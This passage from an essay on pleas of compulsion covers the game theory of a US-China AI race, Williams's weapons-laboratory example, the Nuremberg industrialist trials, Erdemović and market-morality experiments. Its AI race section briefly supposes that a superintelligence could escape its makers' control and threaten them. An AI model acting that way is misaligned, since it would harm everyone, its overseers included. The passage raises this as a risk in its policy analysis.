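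*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more detailed version, in which one country may be ahead of the other. Like the table above, the model has one threshold for pausing when the rival pauses and another for pausing when the rival races. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The temptation to race is strongest when the two countries are nearly level. A country that is well ahead may do best to pause even if the other keeps racing, because racing would risk catastrophe for a victory it is already likely to win. A leading country that claims it has to race therefore needs to show more than that a rival is chasing it. But Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a mutual pause currently looks limited. They also point out that governments act on the danger they perceive, which may be smaller than the real danger.

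### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman examine the case for a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. People who favour racing assume that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that they make the race extremely dangerous.

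They first discuss the danger of war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A country could race without much risk of this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they might win. In the first case, it would have no one to race against. In the second, it probably could not hide data centres of the necessary size. In the third, a race that both sides think they can win leaves no time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

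A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it had built. An AI that could defeat every army would also threaten its makers. It could get ahead of rival projects only by improving very fast, which would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. That undermines the argument that democracies must win the AI race in order to save democracy.

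An example from *The Manhattan Trap* shows why a government may still choose to build a superintelligence despite these dangers. In the example, the US government believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if it does not. It considers Chinese military dominance as bad as losing control, so it will build, even though that puts everyone's survival at risk. But if it could reduce the chance that China builds one to below 10 per cent, it would do better to hold back.

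Katzke and Futerman think that an agreement with inspections could do this, because they see the situation as a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both sides show restraint, 1 each if both race, and 2 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival restrains exceeds one in nine, so even very imperfect inspections could be enough. But the numbers are only illustrative, and a government that thought loss of control very unlikely would not accept them and might see a prisoner's dilemma instead. A president or company head who expected to be among the few in charge might also count the concentration of power as a benefit.

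Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar result by changing one payoff at a time. They consider a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every intellectual task. They start with the prisoner's dilemma as advocates of racing see it, where mutual racing is worth 2. They lower this to 1 because a race increases several separate risks of catastrophe. Even if engineers learn to make AI do what its makers intend, a malicious group could still use it, or a frightened country could still start a preventive war. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use and study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

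These payoffs are the ones in the first table above, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Showing that a race would be awful for everyone does not refute the plea, since in a prisoner's dilemma each side can accept this and still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. A slight lead may not be enough, and a country that falls behind can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Racing and restraint are then equally good against a restrained rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation brings benefits such as joint safety research and less risk of military escalation. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than one third,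 although they ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs.

The last change is the most debatable, because two countries can each refrain from racing without cooperating on anything. But the argument does not depend on the full change. Once the payoff for racing alone has fallen to 3, any further doubt about the prize makes restraint the better choice when the rival is also restrained.

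Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think no such rival exists, since a country has more reason to race if it sees others racing and less if it sees them hold back. Whether China is racing is a separate question. If they are right about how rivals respond, a government that races because it expects its rival to race may cause the rival to do so. It would then be true that the government had a racing rival, but the government would share responsibility for the rival's decision to race.

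### George and the weapons laboratory

Williams invented the best-known example of the replacement argument. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but he is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife has had to take a job, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on if George refuses, and that the job will probably go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously.

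Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much it adds to everyone's well-being, seem bound to tell George to accept the job, since his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), a set of course notes, separates his two objections. The first is that utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what they fail to stop others from doing. The second is that it threatens George's integrity, because it treats his deepest convictions as one more thing to weigh against his salary and his replacement's zeal.

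The appeal to integrity explains why George may refuse, but it is of little use against the powerful. A man who sees nothing wrong with nerve gas can run the laboratory without compromising his integrity. The objection about responsibility is more useful here. If George develops a weapon, it is his work, even if somebody else was available to do it. The availability of a replacement might reduce our blame, but his children's needs seem a better reason for leniency than the zealot who would replace him, and the laboratory's director may have no such needs.

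Glover answers the argument differently because he judges acts by their consequences. He first addresses the claim that one person's contribution is too small to count. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The following week they have moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans and nobody would miss a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers again lose their whole lunch. Glover concludes that when a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it.

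The bandit example refutes a factory owner who says that his smoke makes no noticeable difference to a polluted city, but it doesn't refute the replacement argument. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans between them, unless another bandit is waiting to take his place.

Glover answers the weapons scientist who says that someone else would take the job by looking at side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the other candidates probably would not do. If he refuses on principle, he may make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and he can campaign against it without hypocrisy. If he accepts and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Refusing may also start what Glover calls a spiral, in which refusals spread much as selling a currency makes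 others lose confidence and sell too. Nobody knows in advance how many refusals it takes.

Glover admits that side effects do not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do no good by refusing, but a refusal by someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell could have a great effect. The replacement argument is therefore least convincing when people at the top make it. If the head of a leading laboratory resigned publicly, the laboratory might find a successor within a week, but her reputation would be harder to replace, and some of her staff might follow her.

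Glover is impatient with people who refuse to take part only to keep their own hands clean. He calls their position the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover thinks that such purity may harm others. In another of Williams's examples, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty prisoners. They offer to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Glover would admire the decency of a man who could not bring himself to do it, but would still think that he had made the wrong decision. Green notes that this calculation ignores how giving in to such offers encourages anyone who wants to make others commit violence for him.

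### Better me than a worse rival

In Bernard Williams's example, George can keep a zealot out of a weapons laboratory by taking the job himself, because the laboratory has only one post. But a race between companies has no fixed number of places, so a careful company that enters displaces nobody, and the added competition may make all of them hurry.

The careful company needs to show that its entry lowers the overall chance of disaster, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a reckless company working alone would create a 10 per cent chance of disaster, while a careful one would create a 4 per cent chance if it finished first, which it would do half the time. If competition changed nothing else, the careful company's entry would lower the overall chance to 7 per cent. But competition may lead whichever company wins to skip tests. If that adds 2 percentage points to the winner's risk,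 the overall chance is 9 per cent, and entering still helps a little. If it adds 5 points, the chance is 12 per cent, and the careful company has made disaster more likely even though it is as careful as it says.

The justification works only if the speaker's better conduct outweighs the extra haste. Good intentions are poor evidence of this. Better evidence would be how each company has behaved when safety cost it money, whether the rival slowed down or sped up after the speaker entered, and what the speaker has promised to stop doing and under what conditions. The speaker also has to keep behaving better after winning. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States as it now is would be preferable to one led by China or Russia, but they doubt that American democracy would survive the power that victory would give to a few people.

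People can make this kind of argument sincerely and still be wrong. In German-occupied Europe during the Holocaust, members of the Jewish councils often argued that they had to cooperate because the Germans would otherwise take direct control and make Jews suffer more. Green considers the moral logic valid but says the factual claim usually turned out to be tragically mistaken. The council members acted under German terror, which is a strong reason not to judge them harshly. An executive who makes a similar prediction about a competitor can usually take advice and wait for evidence, and he has a financial reason to believe whatever keeps him in business.

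### What the threat of ruin permits

Hobbes gives a classic argument against lone restraint in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people could live in peace only if they followed certain rules, such as keeping their agreements, which he called laws of nature. But he did not require anyone to follow these rules when nobody else did, because that person would become prey to others and, in words that Green quotes, procure "his own certain ruin".

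Hobbes did not release such a person from every duty. The laws of nature still bind him in conscience, by which Hobbes means that he must want everyone to follow them. He must also seek peace as far as he has hope of obtaining it. Once he has "sufficient security" that others will keep the rules towards him, he must keep them too. If he then refuses, Hobbes says, he is seeking war.

Many pleas of compulsion fail Hobbes's test. A mill owner whose profit would fall by a quarter is not facing certain ruin. An owner who does face ruin but lobbies against a law that would bind his competitors does not want the rule to take effect. A government that races to build a weapon and rejects an offer of mutual inspections without examining it is hardly seeking peace. But the test is lenient in one respect, because it barely accounts for people outside the rivalry who suffer when rivals copy one another,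 such as the workers who breathe the dust in competing factories.

Green takes more account of third parties. He offers five conditions for deciding when a widespread but undesirable practice in business is morally justified:

- One condition is that refusing would unavoidably cause the speaker serious harm. Going out of business counts, but a loss that he could reasonably avoid in some other way does not.
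- Another concerns direct harm to other people. A threat to a firm's sales, for example, would not justify physical violence.
- Two more concern example. Taking part should not encourage others to behave badly, and refusing should not be a way of getting them to stop.
- The remaining condition is that refusing would unavoidably lead to worse harm to others. This is the argument of the Jewish councils, and Green insists that it cannot stand alone.

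Green goes beyond the effects of example that Glover counts and asks what would follow if the conduct became an openly acknowledged rule. Suppose a firm pays a small bribe to get its goods through customs. Nobody may find out, so the payment may corrupt no one else. But if firms were openly allowed to pay whenever a customs officer threatened to hold up their goods, officers would have a reason to make such threats.

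The philosopher Richard De George replied to Green in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991). He noted that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if ten just men could be found there, but did not claim that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did. Green could accept this, because his conditions depend on what would happen to the person making the excuse and to others if that person refused, not on popularity as such. A manager who can show what would happen needs to mention that everyone is doing it only as evidence that refusing would be harmful.

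### What someone who cannot hold back alone still owes

Premise 4 is about a sacrifice that does no good. Someone who can prove that stopping alone would be useless has therefore shown this about only one of his options.

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty, because each side gains by breaking a promise of restraint. Suppose a law or treaty fines each racer 1.5 points. Against a restrained rival, racing then gives 2.5 instead of 4, and restraint gives 3. Against a racing rival, racing gives −0.5 and restraint gives 0. Any fine greater than 1 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. A person trapped in such a race ought to support a penalty that also applies to himself, as the Staffordshire potters did when they petitioned for a law.

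Competing states have no common government to impose the fine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point, and discuss a proposal that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. They are unsure whether this proposal is wise, because a government that mistakenly believed its rival was secretly training a powerful system might fire missiles at a data centre.

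In an assurance game the rivals mainly need evidence about each other, so each ought to find out what the other is doing and make its own restraint easy to check. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible for superintelligence because building it would take huge data centres, which other countries can observe. A state could also train its largest models away from its military computers, so that inspectors would learn few secrets. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread the work over many smaller sites. A government that exaggerates its rival's progress makes the problem worse, because it gives its own side a reason to race and gives the rival a reason to expect it to race.

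Anyone who says "I would stop if they did" should be willing to say so publicly, and to say what evidence would satisfy him. He loses very little by doing this if he means it, and it gives the rival a reason to revise its expectations. Fairness requires him to keep his word if the rival does hold back. If he then raced alone, his payoff in the first table would rise from 3 to 4 and his rival's would fall from 3 to 0, so he could no longer claim that he was only protecting himself.

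Finally, he owes something to the people he harms in the meantime. The ten shirtmakers still earned $1 a shirt after they all switched off their fans, too little for any of them to switch the fans back on alone. But if masks cost 10 cents a shirt and a doctor's visits another 20, an owner could pay for both and still earn 70 cents.

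## What have courts said when powerful defendants pleaded compulsion?

In 1947 and 1948, American military tribunals at Nuremberg had to rule on pleas of compulsion in three trials of German industrialists. The defendants ran the Flick steel and coal group, the chemical company IG Farben and the arms maker Krupp, all of which had used forced labour during the Second World War. They pleaded that the Nazi state had left them no alternative. The judges excused some of them and convicted others, and had to explain why.

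### What the law accepts as compulsion

Lawyers call it duress when the threat comes from another person and necessity when the pressure comes from circumstances, as when a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a cabin to survive. Courts often blur the two. The Nuremberg judges spoke of necessity even though the alleged threats came from officials. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, merges them in Article 31(1)(d), as Moran notes in *A perspective on the Rome Statute's defence of duress*.

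The article, quoted in CJAD's *Duress*, a page of an online legal database, sets demanding conditions. The defendant or another person must face a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm. The defendant must act "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid that threat, so someone who could safely have walked away has no defence. She must also not intend to cause a greater harm than the one she is trying to avoid.

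"Imminent" rules out a general fear of what might happen one day. In 2021 the court rejected the plea of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, the Ugandan rebel group that had abducted him as a child. His lawyers argued that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, would have had him killed for disobedience. The judges found no such threat at the time of his crimes, noting that he had risen to a senior rank and sometimes defied Kony, and that other fighters had escaped.

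A threat to a company's profits fails as a defence because bankruptcy is neither death nor bodily harm. The article also covers threats that come from circumstances beyond the defendant's control, so a threat can be impersonal and still qualify. In principle, this leaves room for structural compulsion, but of a kind that workers face more often than owners do. A labourer whose child will starve if he disobeys comes much closer to meeting the conditions than a landowner whose estate will earn less.

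### Flick's freight cars

The judges estimated that Germany forcibly deported at least five million people from the countries it occupied to work for its war effort. State labour offices assigned these deportees, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates to factories.

In December 1947, the Flick tribunal found that managers had little say in the use of forced labour. Officials set production quotas and punished firms that missed them, and a plant that reported a shortage of workers received whomever the labour office sent. The secret police were ready to punish anyone who obstructed the system. The judges therefore accepted the plea of necessity from four of the six defendants: Otto Steinbrinck, Odilo Burkart, Konrad Kaletsch and Hermann Terberger.

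A Nuremberg tribunal rejected this defense from Friedrich Flick and his deputy Bernhard Weiss. Weiss had sought a larger order for freight cars than the government's quota required, and had then helped to obtain Russian prisoners of war to build them. Flick knew and approved. The tribunal found that the plant's managers had initiated these steps to keep the plant running near capacity, not out of fear or compulsion. The judges in the Krupp case later quoted this passage, which appears in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX*.

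According to the same passage, the war effort did require everyone to produce as much as possible. Weiss was therefore doing what the state wanted, but nobody had to threaten him into it.

### IG Farben at Auschwitz

IG Farben was so large that prosecutors called it "a state within a state". It employed 187,700 people in 1942 and held stakes in about 900 other firms. Its managers argued that even they could not have refused forced labour, and the judges largely believed them. The judges wrote in *The IG Farben Trial* (US Military Tribunal Nuremberg, 1948) that the regime would have treated open refusal as sabotage and retaliated at once. They also cited credible evidence that Hitler would have welcomed the chance to make an example of a Farben leader.

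The tribunal concluded from the Flick judgment and others that an order excuses a defendant only if it deprives him of a moral choice. He cannot plead necessity if he was responsible for the order's existence or execution, went beyond what it required, or acted on his own initiative.

The first exception fits Hermann Roechling, a steel manufacturer whom a French tribunal had convicted a month earlier. He had urged the government to conscript Belgians aged 18 to 25, which would have supplied about 200,000 workers.

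The tribunal acquitted 18 of the 23 Farben defendants of the forced labour charges. It expressly relied on necessity for eight plant leaders, who had accepted the workers but whom the prosecution had not proved to have sought them out. It acquitted the other ten because it found too little evidence of their personal involvement.

The five convictions centred on Auschwitz. Farben wanted a new factory for buna, a synthetic rubber, and chose a site near the concentration camp on the recommendation of Otto Ambros, its rubber expert. The state favoured the project but did not compel the choice of site, and Farben planned from the start to use prisoners to build the factory. According to Fritz ter Meer, Ambros's superior, the camp's commandant wanted to keep his prisoners inside the camp. The judges inferred that nobody had pressed Farben to use them.

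In 1942 the company paid for a separate camp, Monowitz, to house them. Farben gave the prisoners hot soup at noon, and the judges found that it had not deliberately pursued an inhumane policy. But the food and clothing were inadequate, and the SS sent many of those who could no longer work to the gas chambers at Birkenau. Rumours of these selections drove prisoners to work until they collapsed.

Besides Ambros and ter Meer, the tribunal convicted chief engineer Walter Duerrfeld, fuel expert Heinrich Buetefisch, and Carl Krauch. Krauch also held a government post in which he distributed labour to chemical plants. In January 1944 he wrote to another official that his staff's "initiative" in procuring labour "must not be repressed in the future".

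### Krupp and the will of the state

A day after the Farben judgment, another tribunal convicted 11 of 12 Krupp defendants on the same kind of charge. It acquitted the twelfth, Karl Pfirsch, for lack of evidence.

Farben's lawyers and the Krupp judges relied on the same section of an American textbook, Wharton's *Criminal Law*. The lawyers had quoted its remark that necessity "creates the law, it supersedes rules", as Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII* records. The judges quoted a stricter passage, under which the defendant must have acted to avoid an evil "both serious and irreparable", with no other adequate way out, and the remedy must not be out of proportion to the evil.

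The judges in *United States v Krupp* (1948) were willing to assume that the regime was as tyrannical as the defendants said. They said that what mattered was the danger each man honestly believed he was in, which helps a defendant who was sincerely mistaken. But they held that a threat excuses a person only if it makes him do what he otherwise would not have done. He has no defence if his will is not overpowered but "coincides" with the will of those giving the orders. They found that the firm had shown an "ardent desire" to employ forced labour.

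The judges then asked what the defendants had stood to lose. At worst, they reasoned, Alfried Krupp would probably have lost the plant he owned, and the others would have lost their posts. The judges compared this with the treatment of the workers, whom the firm had exposed daily to hunger and air raids. They wrote that even if the defendants had been sent to a concentration camp for refusing, they would have been no worse off than their thousands of victims.

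The judges also complained of a "flat contradiction" in the defence, in a passage reproduced by Mazal Library. The defendants said they had to obey every directive, yet they claimed credit for defying the Gestapo, the secret police, to help their workers. For example, the Gestapo had ordered interference with the pregnancies of workers from eastern Europe, and the defence said the firm had fully backed a company doctor who did not want to comply.

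Comparing the two claims is fair, but it has the awkward result that a manager who took risks for his workers supplies evidence against himself, while one who did nothing for them does not. A person may also be able to defy one order but not all of them.

### Did the judges contradict one another?

The table gives the results on forced labour only. Some of the defendants acquitted of it were convicted of other crimes, such as plunder.

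| Trial | Defendants | Convicted | Why the plea failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flick | 6 | 2 | They sought extra production and prisoners to carry it out |
| IG Farben | 23 | 5 | They took the initiative in obtaining or using forced labour |
| Krupp | 12 | 11 | They wanted the labour, and the harm they did outweighed the risk they faced |

The Krupp judges said the Flick case differed on its facts, because the Flick defendants had not wanted forced workers. Krupp is harder to reconcile with Farben. The Farben rule would excuse a manager who never asked for forced workers but was delighted when they arrived, because he showed no initiative. The Krupp rule would not excuse him, because his will agreed with that of the state.

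Paul Hebert, one of the Farben judges, made much the same criticism of his colleagues in a dissent. He would have convicted 15 more defendants. In his view, Farben had largely set its own quotas, and its directors accepted forced labour because they needed workers. One director had testified that "we simply did not have enough workers any longer." The majority thought it relevant that Farben would have preferred free workers. Hebert replied that a defendant who would have preferred not to commit a crime is still guilty of it.

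In reply, Hebert separates the threat of punishment from the shortage of labour, two pressures that the defendants had treated as one. To find out which of them moved a manager, one can ask whether he would still have taken the prisoners if the threat had disappeared and the shortage had remained. If so, he had a business reason for using them, and the threat does not excuse him.

Hebert also objected that, under the law governing the tribunals, the fact that a defendant acted on his government's order "does not free him from responsibility" but may reduce his punishment. He feared that if orders and terror together made a complete defence, a dictatorship could authorise any crime by decree and only Hitler would be to blame.

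The tribunals also disagreed about the facts. The Farben judges thought that a director who refused would have met drastic retaliation, while the Krupp judges thought he would probably have lost his job or his factory. Two details in the Krupp case support the Krupp judges' view. The army dismissed a General Thoenissen for refusing to deport French workers, and Ewald Loeser, a Krupp director, resigned during the war over a policy disagreement. The Gestapo later arrested Loeser, but in connection with the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. These cases show that some people in high positions could refuse or leave without being shot, though they don't prove what would have happened to a Farben director who publicly refused to meet his quota.

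Many critics thought the punishments too light. The five men convicted over forced labour at Farben received six to eight years. Josiah DuBois, who led the prosecution, wrote that the sentences were light enough to please a chicken thief. The Krupp tribunal sentenced Alfried Krupp to 12 years and confiscated his property, but in 1951 the American High Commissioner for Germany, John McCloy, released him and returned his property. By 1956 ter Meer was chairman of the supervisory board of Bayer, one of Farben's successors.

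### A soldier with a gun at his head

Unlike the industrialists, whose danger was open to argument, Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, described a threat of instant death. In July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, he took part in the shooting of about 1,200 Muslim civilians. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, he recalled killing about 70 of them. He said he had refused at first, and that his comrades had told him he could line up with the victims instead.

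Erdemović pleaded guilty before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). ICTY's *Erdemović Case* (1997) reports that in October 1997 its appeals judges ruled by three to two that duress "does not afford a complete defence" to a soldier who has killed innocent people. Duress could only reduce the soldier's sentence. The judges also ordered a new plea because Erdemović had not properly understood the first one. He pleaded guilty again and received five years instead of the original ten.

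Judges McDonald and Vohrah, in the majority, wanted the law to protect civilians by not permitting soldiers to kill them, even under threat. The presiding judge, Antonio Cassese, dissented, as did Judge Stephen. Lubaale (2025), in *The Defence Of Duress Inconsistent International Criminal Court Rulings*, explains that Cassese thought such policy reasoning breached the principle that courts may punish only what the law already forbids. He also thought criminal law should set standards people can realistically meet, without demanding martyrdom.

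Cassese accepted that a man can rarely justify killing others to save himself, since the harm he does is at least as great as the harm he avoids. But he thought the balance might change if the victims would have died whatever the man did. If Erdemović's account was true, refusing would have added his own death and saved no one. These are the most favourable conditions for the replacement argument, and three of the five judges still did not accept it as a full defence. An executive who says that a competitor would have done the same thing is also making the replacement argument, but his case is weaker than Erdemović's because nobody threatened to kill him.

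The Rome Statute, which states adopted in 1998, does not exclude killing from the defence of duress. Judges must decide whether the defendant intended to cause a greater harm than the one they sought to avoid.

### Why did you become a cog?

Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, presented himself at his 1961 trial in Jerusalem as a small cog in a large machine. Hannah Arendt, who attended the trial, discussed this defence in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) and in the essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964). She agreed that "cog" can describe an official well, and that a political scientist studying a bureaucracy should notice that it can replace any member and carry on as before.

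A court, however, tries a person, not a system. Arendt thought that if a defendant says he was only a cog, the judge should ask why he became one, or why he remained one under such circumstances. She compared an official who says anyone else could have done his job to a criminal who cites crime figures and says somebody had to commit the day's expected number of offences. Even if the figures are accurate, he still committed the offence.

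Arendt thought the system should count as a circumstance that may reduce blame, just as a court may consider a thief's poverty without excusing the theft.

Her question is harder for the powerful to answer than for the weak. A conscript can say that the army forced him to serve. Ambros would have had to explain why he recommended a site beside a concentration camp, and the other Krupp directors would have had to explain why they stayed after Loeser left. Leaving would not have freed any prisoners, and some managers may have stayed in the hope of protecting people. Arendt distrusted that reason because she thought people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil.

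Arendt also denied that a legal excuse settles the moral question. She borrowed an example from the novelist Mary McCarthy, who said that a man who points a gun at you and tells you to kill your friend is only tempting you. Arendt allowed that such a temptation may excuse the killing in law, but not that it makes the killing right. This seems harsh on someone in Erdemović's position, but it is easier to accept about a director whose worst fear was losing his seat on the board.

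### From dictatorship to competition

A plea of compulsion failed for Krupp, even though Hitler's regime could send a firm's directors to a concentration camp. The plea should therefore be harder to make for a company that fears only losing customers to its competitors, at least when the harm is comparable.

The test of initiative needs more care outside a dictatorship. The state set Weiss a quota of freight cars, and everything beyond it was his own doing. A firm in a market has no quota, and it may fail if it never looks for a cheaper supplier or a new product, so its initiative does not prove that it was free to do otherwise. One has to ask whether the firm needed to take that particular step to survive.

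An acquittal also does not show that a defendant did nothing wrong. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed a particular crime, but some kinds of responsibility, such as political responsibility, do not depend on guilt. Hebert voted to acquit the Farben directors of preparing a war of aggression because he doubted that the prosecution had proved they knew of Hitler's plans. But he objected to his colleagues clearing them "even of moral guilt".

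Many harmful acts never reach a criminal court because they are legal. A cotton master who kept grown women at their machines for thirteen hours a day in 1840 broke no law, so no magistrate had any reason to ask whether competition had compelled him, although the women themselves had good reason to.

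## How much choice do people under competitive pressure have?

No court examined whether a cotton mill owner could have afforded a shorter working day. Social scientists have since looked for evidence on such questions in laboratories, banks and finance ministries.

Such evidence matters for Steven Lukes's view that people have power only where they could have acted otherwise. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that we look for powerful people largely to find out who is responsible, an idea he took from the American sociologist C. Wright Mills.

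In *The Causes of World War Three* (1958), Mills used the word "fate" only for events that nobody decides and that result from countless small choices by people who cannot foresee or control the combined effect. An example is the price of wheat in a country of small farms. Mills thought fate in this sense was declining in the United States, where a few men at the top of the corporations, the armed forces and the government could now make decisions as large as dropping the atomic bomb. He accused these men of presenting their own decisions as fate.

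People in high positions do not always have much room to choose. A bank's chief executive may control billions of dollars and still lose his job if he ignores a fashion that clients and shareholders like. To test his claim that he had no choice, we need to know how much slack he had. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year and needs $4 million of it to pay its debts. It can afford any act of restraint that costs less than $6 million. The first two figures are in its accounts. The cost of restraint is much harder to find, because it depends on how customers and rivals would react, and nobody can observe that until some firm holds back.

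### Mice and money

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) gave people a choice between receiving money and saving the life of a mouse. Of 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46 per cent) chose €10 and let the experimenters gas the mouse. Others traded in a market, where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20 and the mouse died if they agreed. In this market, 26 of 36 sellers (72 per cent) accepted €10 or less. The share was 76 per cent in a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reports that the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10 in the larger market.

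Falk and Szech concluded from an experiment that markets erode moral values. In *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* (2013), the philosophers Luetge and Rusch objected that real markets have very different rules, and that the experiment does not identify an institution that would do less damage.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a more specific problem. In Falk and Szech's experiment, people who decided alone chose once, while pairs of traders bargained for ten rounds. Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller accepted in any round, so a trader had ten chances to give in. Bartling and colleagues ran a new experiment in Zurich that separated the effect of trading from the effect of choosing repeatedly. Participants could give up a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India,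 instead of a mouse's life. The table gives the share of people willing, at least once, to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% (42 of 102) | 69.4% (68 of 98) |
| Market | 41.8% (41 of 98) | 74.5% (79 of 106) |

Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But the market made no difference to people who decided once, and the gap of five percentage points after ten rounds is small enough to be chance. The difference came from repetition, partly but not entirely because the measure counted each person's worst round. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price over the ten rounds instead, the shares were about 57 per cent both with and without a market, still well above 41 per cent.

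Many people kept to their standard in some rounds and dropped it in others. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a decent choice in one round may have felt like permission for a selfish one later. If so, a manager who faces the same temptation every quarter might eventually give in even without a competitor.

Nobody in either experiment was under compulsion, since a participant who refused every offer went home with only a little less money. The experiments can therefore show how people behave in a market when they are tempted or when others are doing the same thing, but not how they behave when they risk ruin.

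### When someone else will do it

In a market with many traders, a person who refuses to trade may also expect someone else to make the trade. Falk and Szech (2017) isolated this expectation in a working paper, later published with Thomas Neuber as *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). They put 128 people into groups of eight and assigned eight mice to each group. Each person could take €10 or refuse it, without knowing what the others did. If even one person took the money, all eight mice died.

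In these groups, 58.6 per cent took the money, compared with 46 per cent of people who decided alone about a single mouse. Every group lost its mice, but the extra selfishness had almost nothing to do with that, because the mice survived only if all eight members refused. If 54 per cent of people refuse, as they did when deciding alone, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.54 to the eighth power, or less than 1 per cent. Anyone who thought the mice would die whatever they did was almost certainly right.

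People's behaviour depended heavily on whether they expected others in their group to take the money. Seventeen participants guessed that nobody else would, so that the mice's lives depended on them alone, and only one of them took it. People who had taken the money might have reported gloomy guesses to excuse themselves. To check for this, the researchers ran a version with donations to a children's cancer charity and asked outsiders to predict the results. The outsiders' guesses were very similar to the participants'. In the mouse experiment, about 18 per cent of those who saw no chance of saving the mice still refused the money.

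*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) found a larger effect in a market where each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one version traders could exchange only one unit each, so a refusal reduced the total traded. In another, any trader could supply the whole market, so a refusal changed nothing. Only 16 per cent of participants in the first version attempted trades that brought a tiny gain and did comparatively great harm, but 83 per cent did in the second. Participants judged such trading about equally inappropriate in both versions, so most of those in the second were doing something they thought wrong.

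Bartling and Özdemir were more hopeful in a 2017 version of their paper, reporting that people did not use the replacement excuse when a social norm clearly condemned the selfish act, but did when no such norm existed. In the 2023 version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, they wrote more cautiously that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

This is hard to reconcile with Ziegler and colleagues, whose traders had a norm and ignored it. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tried to resolve the conflict by surveying 2,369 Germans. Respondents chose, for example, between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris that would emit 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide and a €110 train journey that would emit 24. The researchers reminded some respondents that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. Those respondents made more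 selfish choices and also came to think such choices more common and more acceptable. Holzmann (2026) reports the same pattern in a dissertation. An excuse may therefore weaken the norm that would otherwise limit its use. If so, industry leaders who keep repeating that a rival would do the same may be changing what their employees consider acceptable.

### Forty-five ways to test competition

Because a single experiment's result may depend on some detail of its design, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design an online test of whether competition makes people behave worse. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs. In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for 10 pence per correct answer. Those in the competitive condition could earn another 70 pence by reporting a higher score than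 an opponent, and the researchers measured how much people exaggerated.

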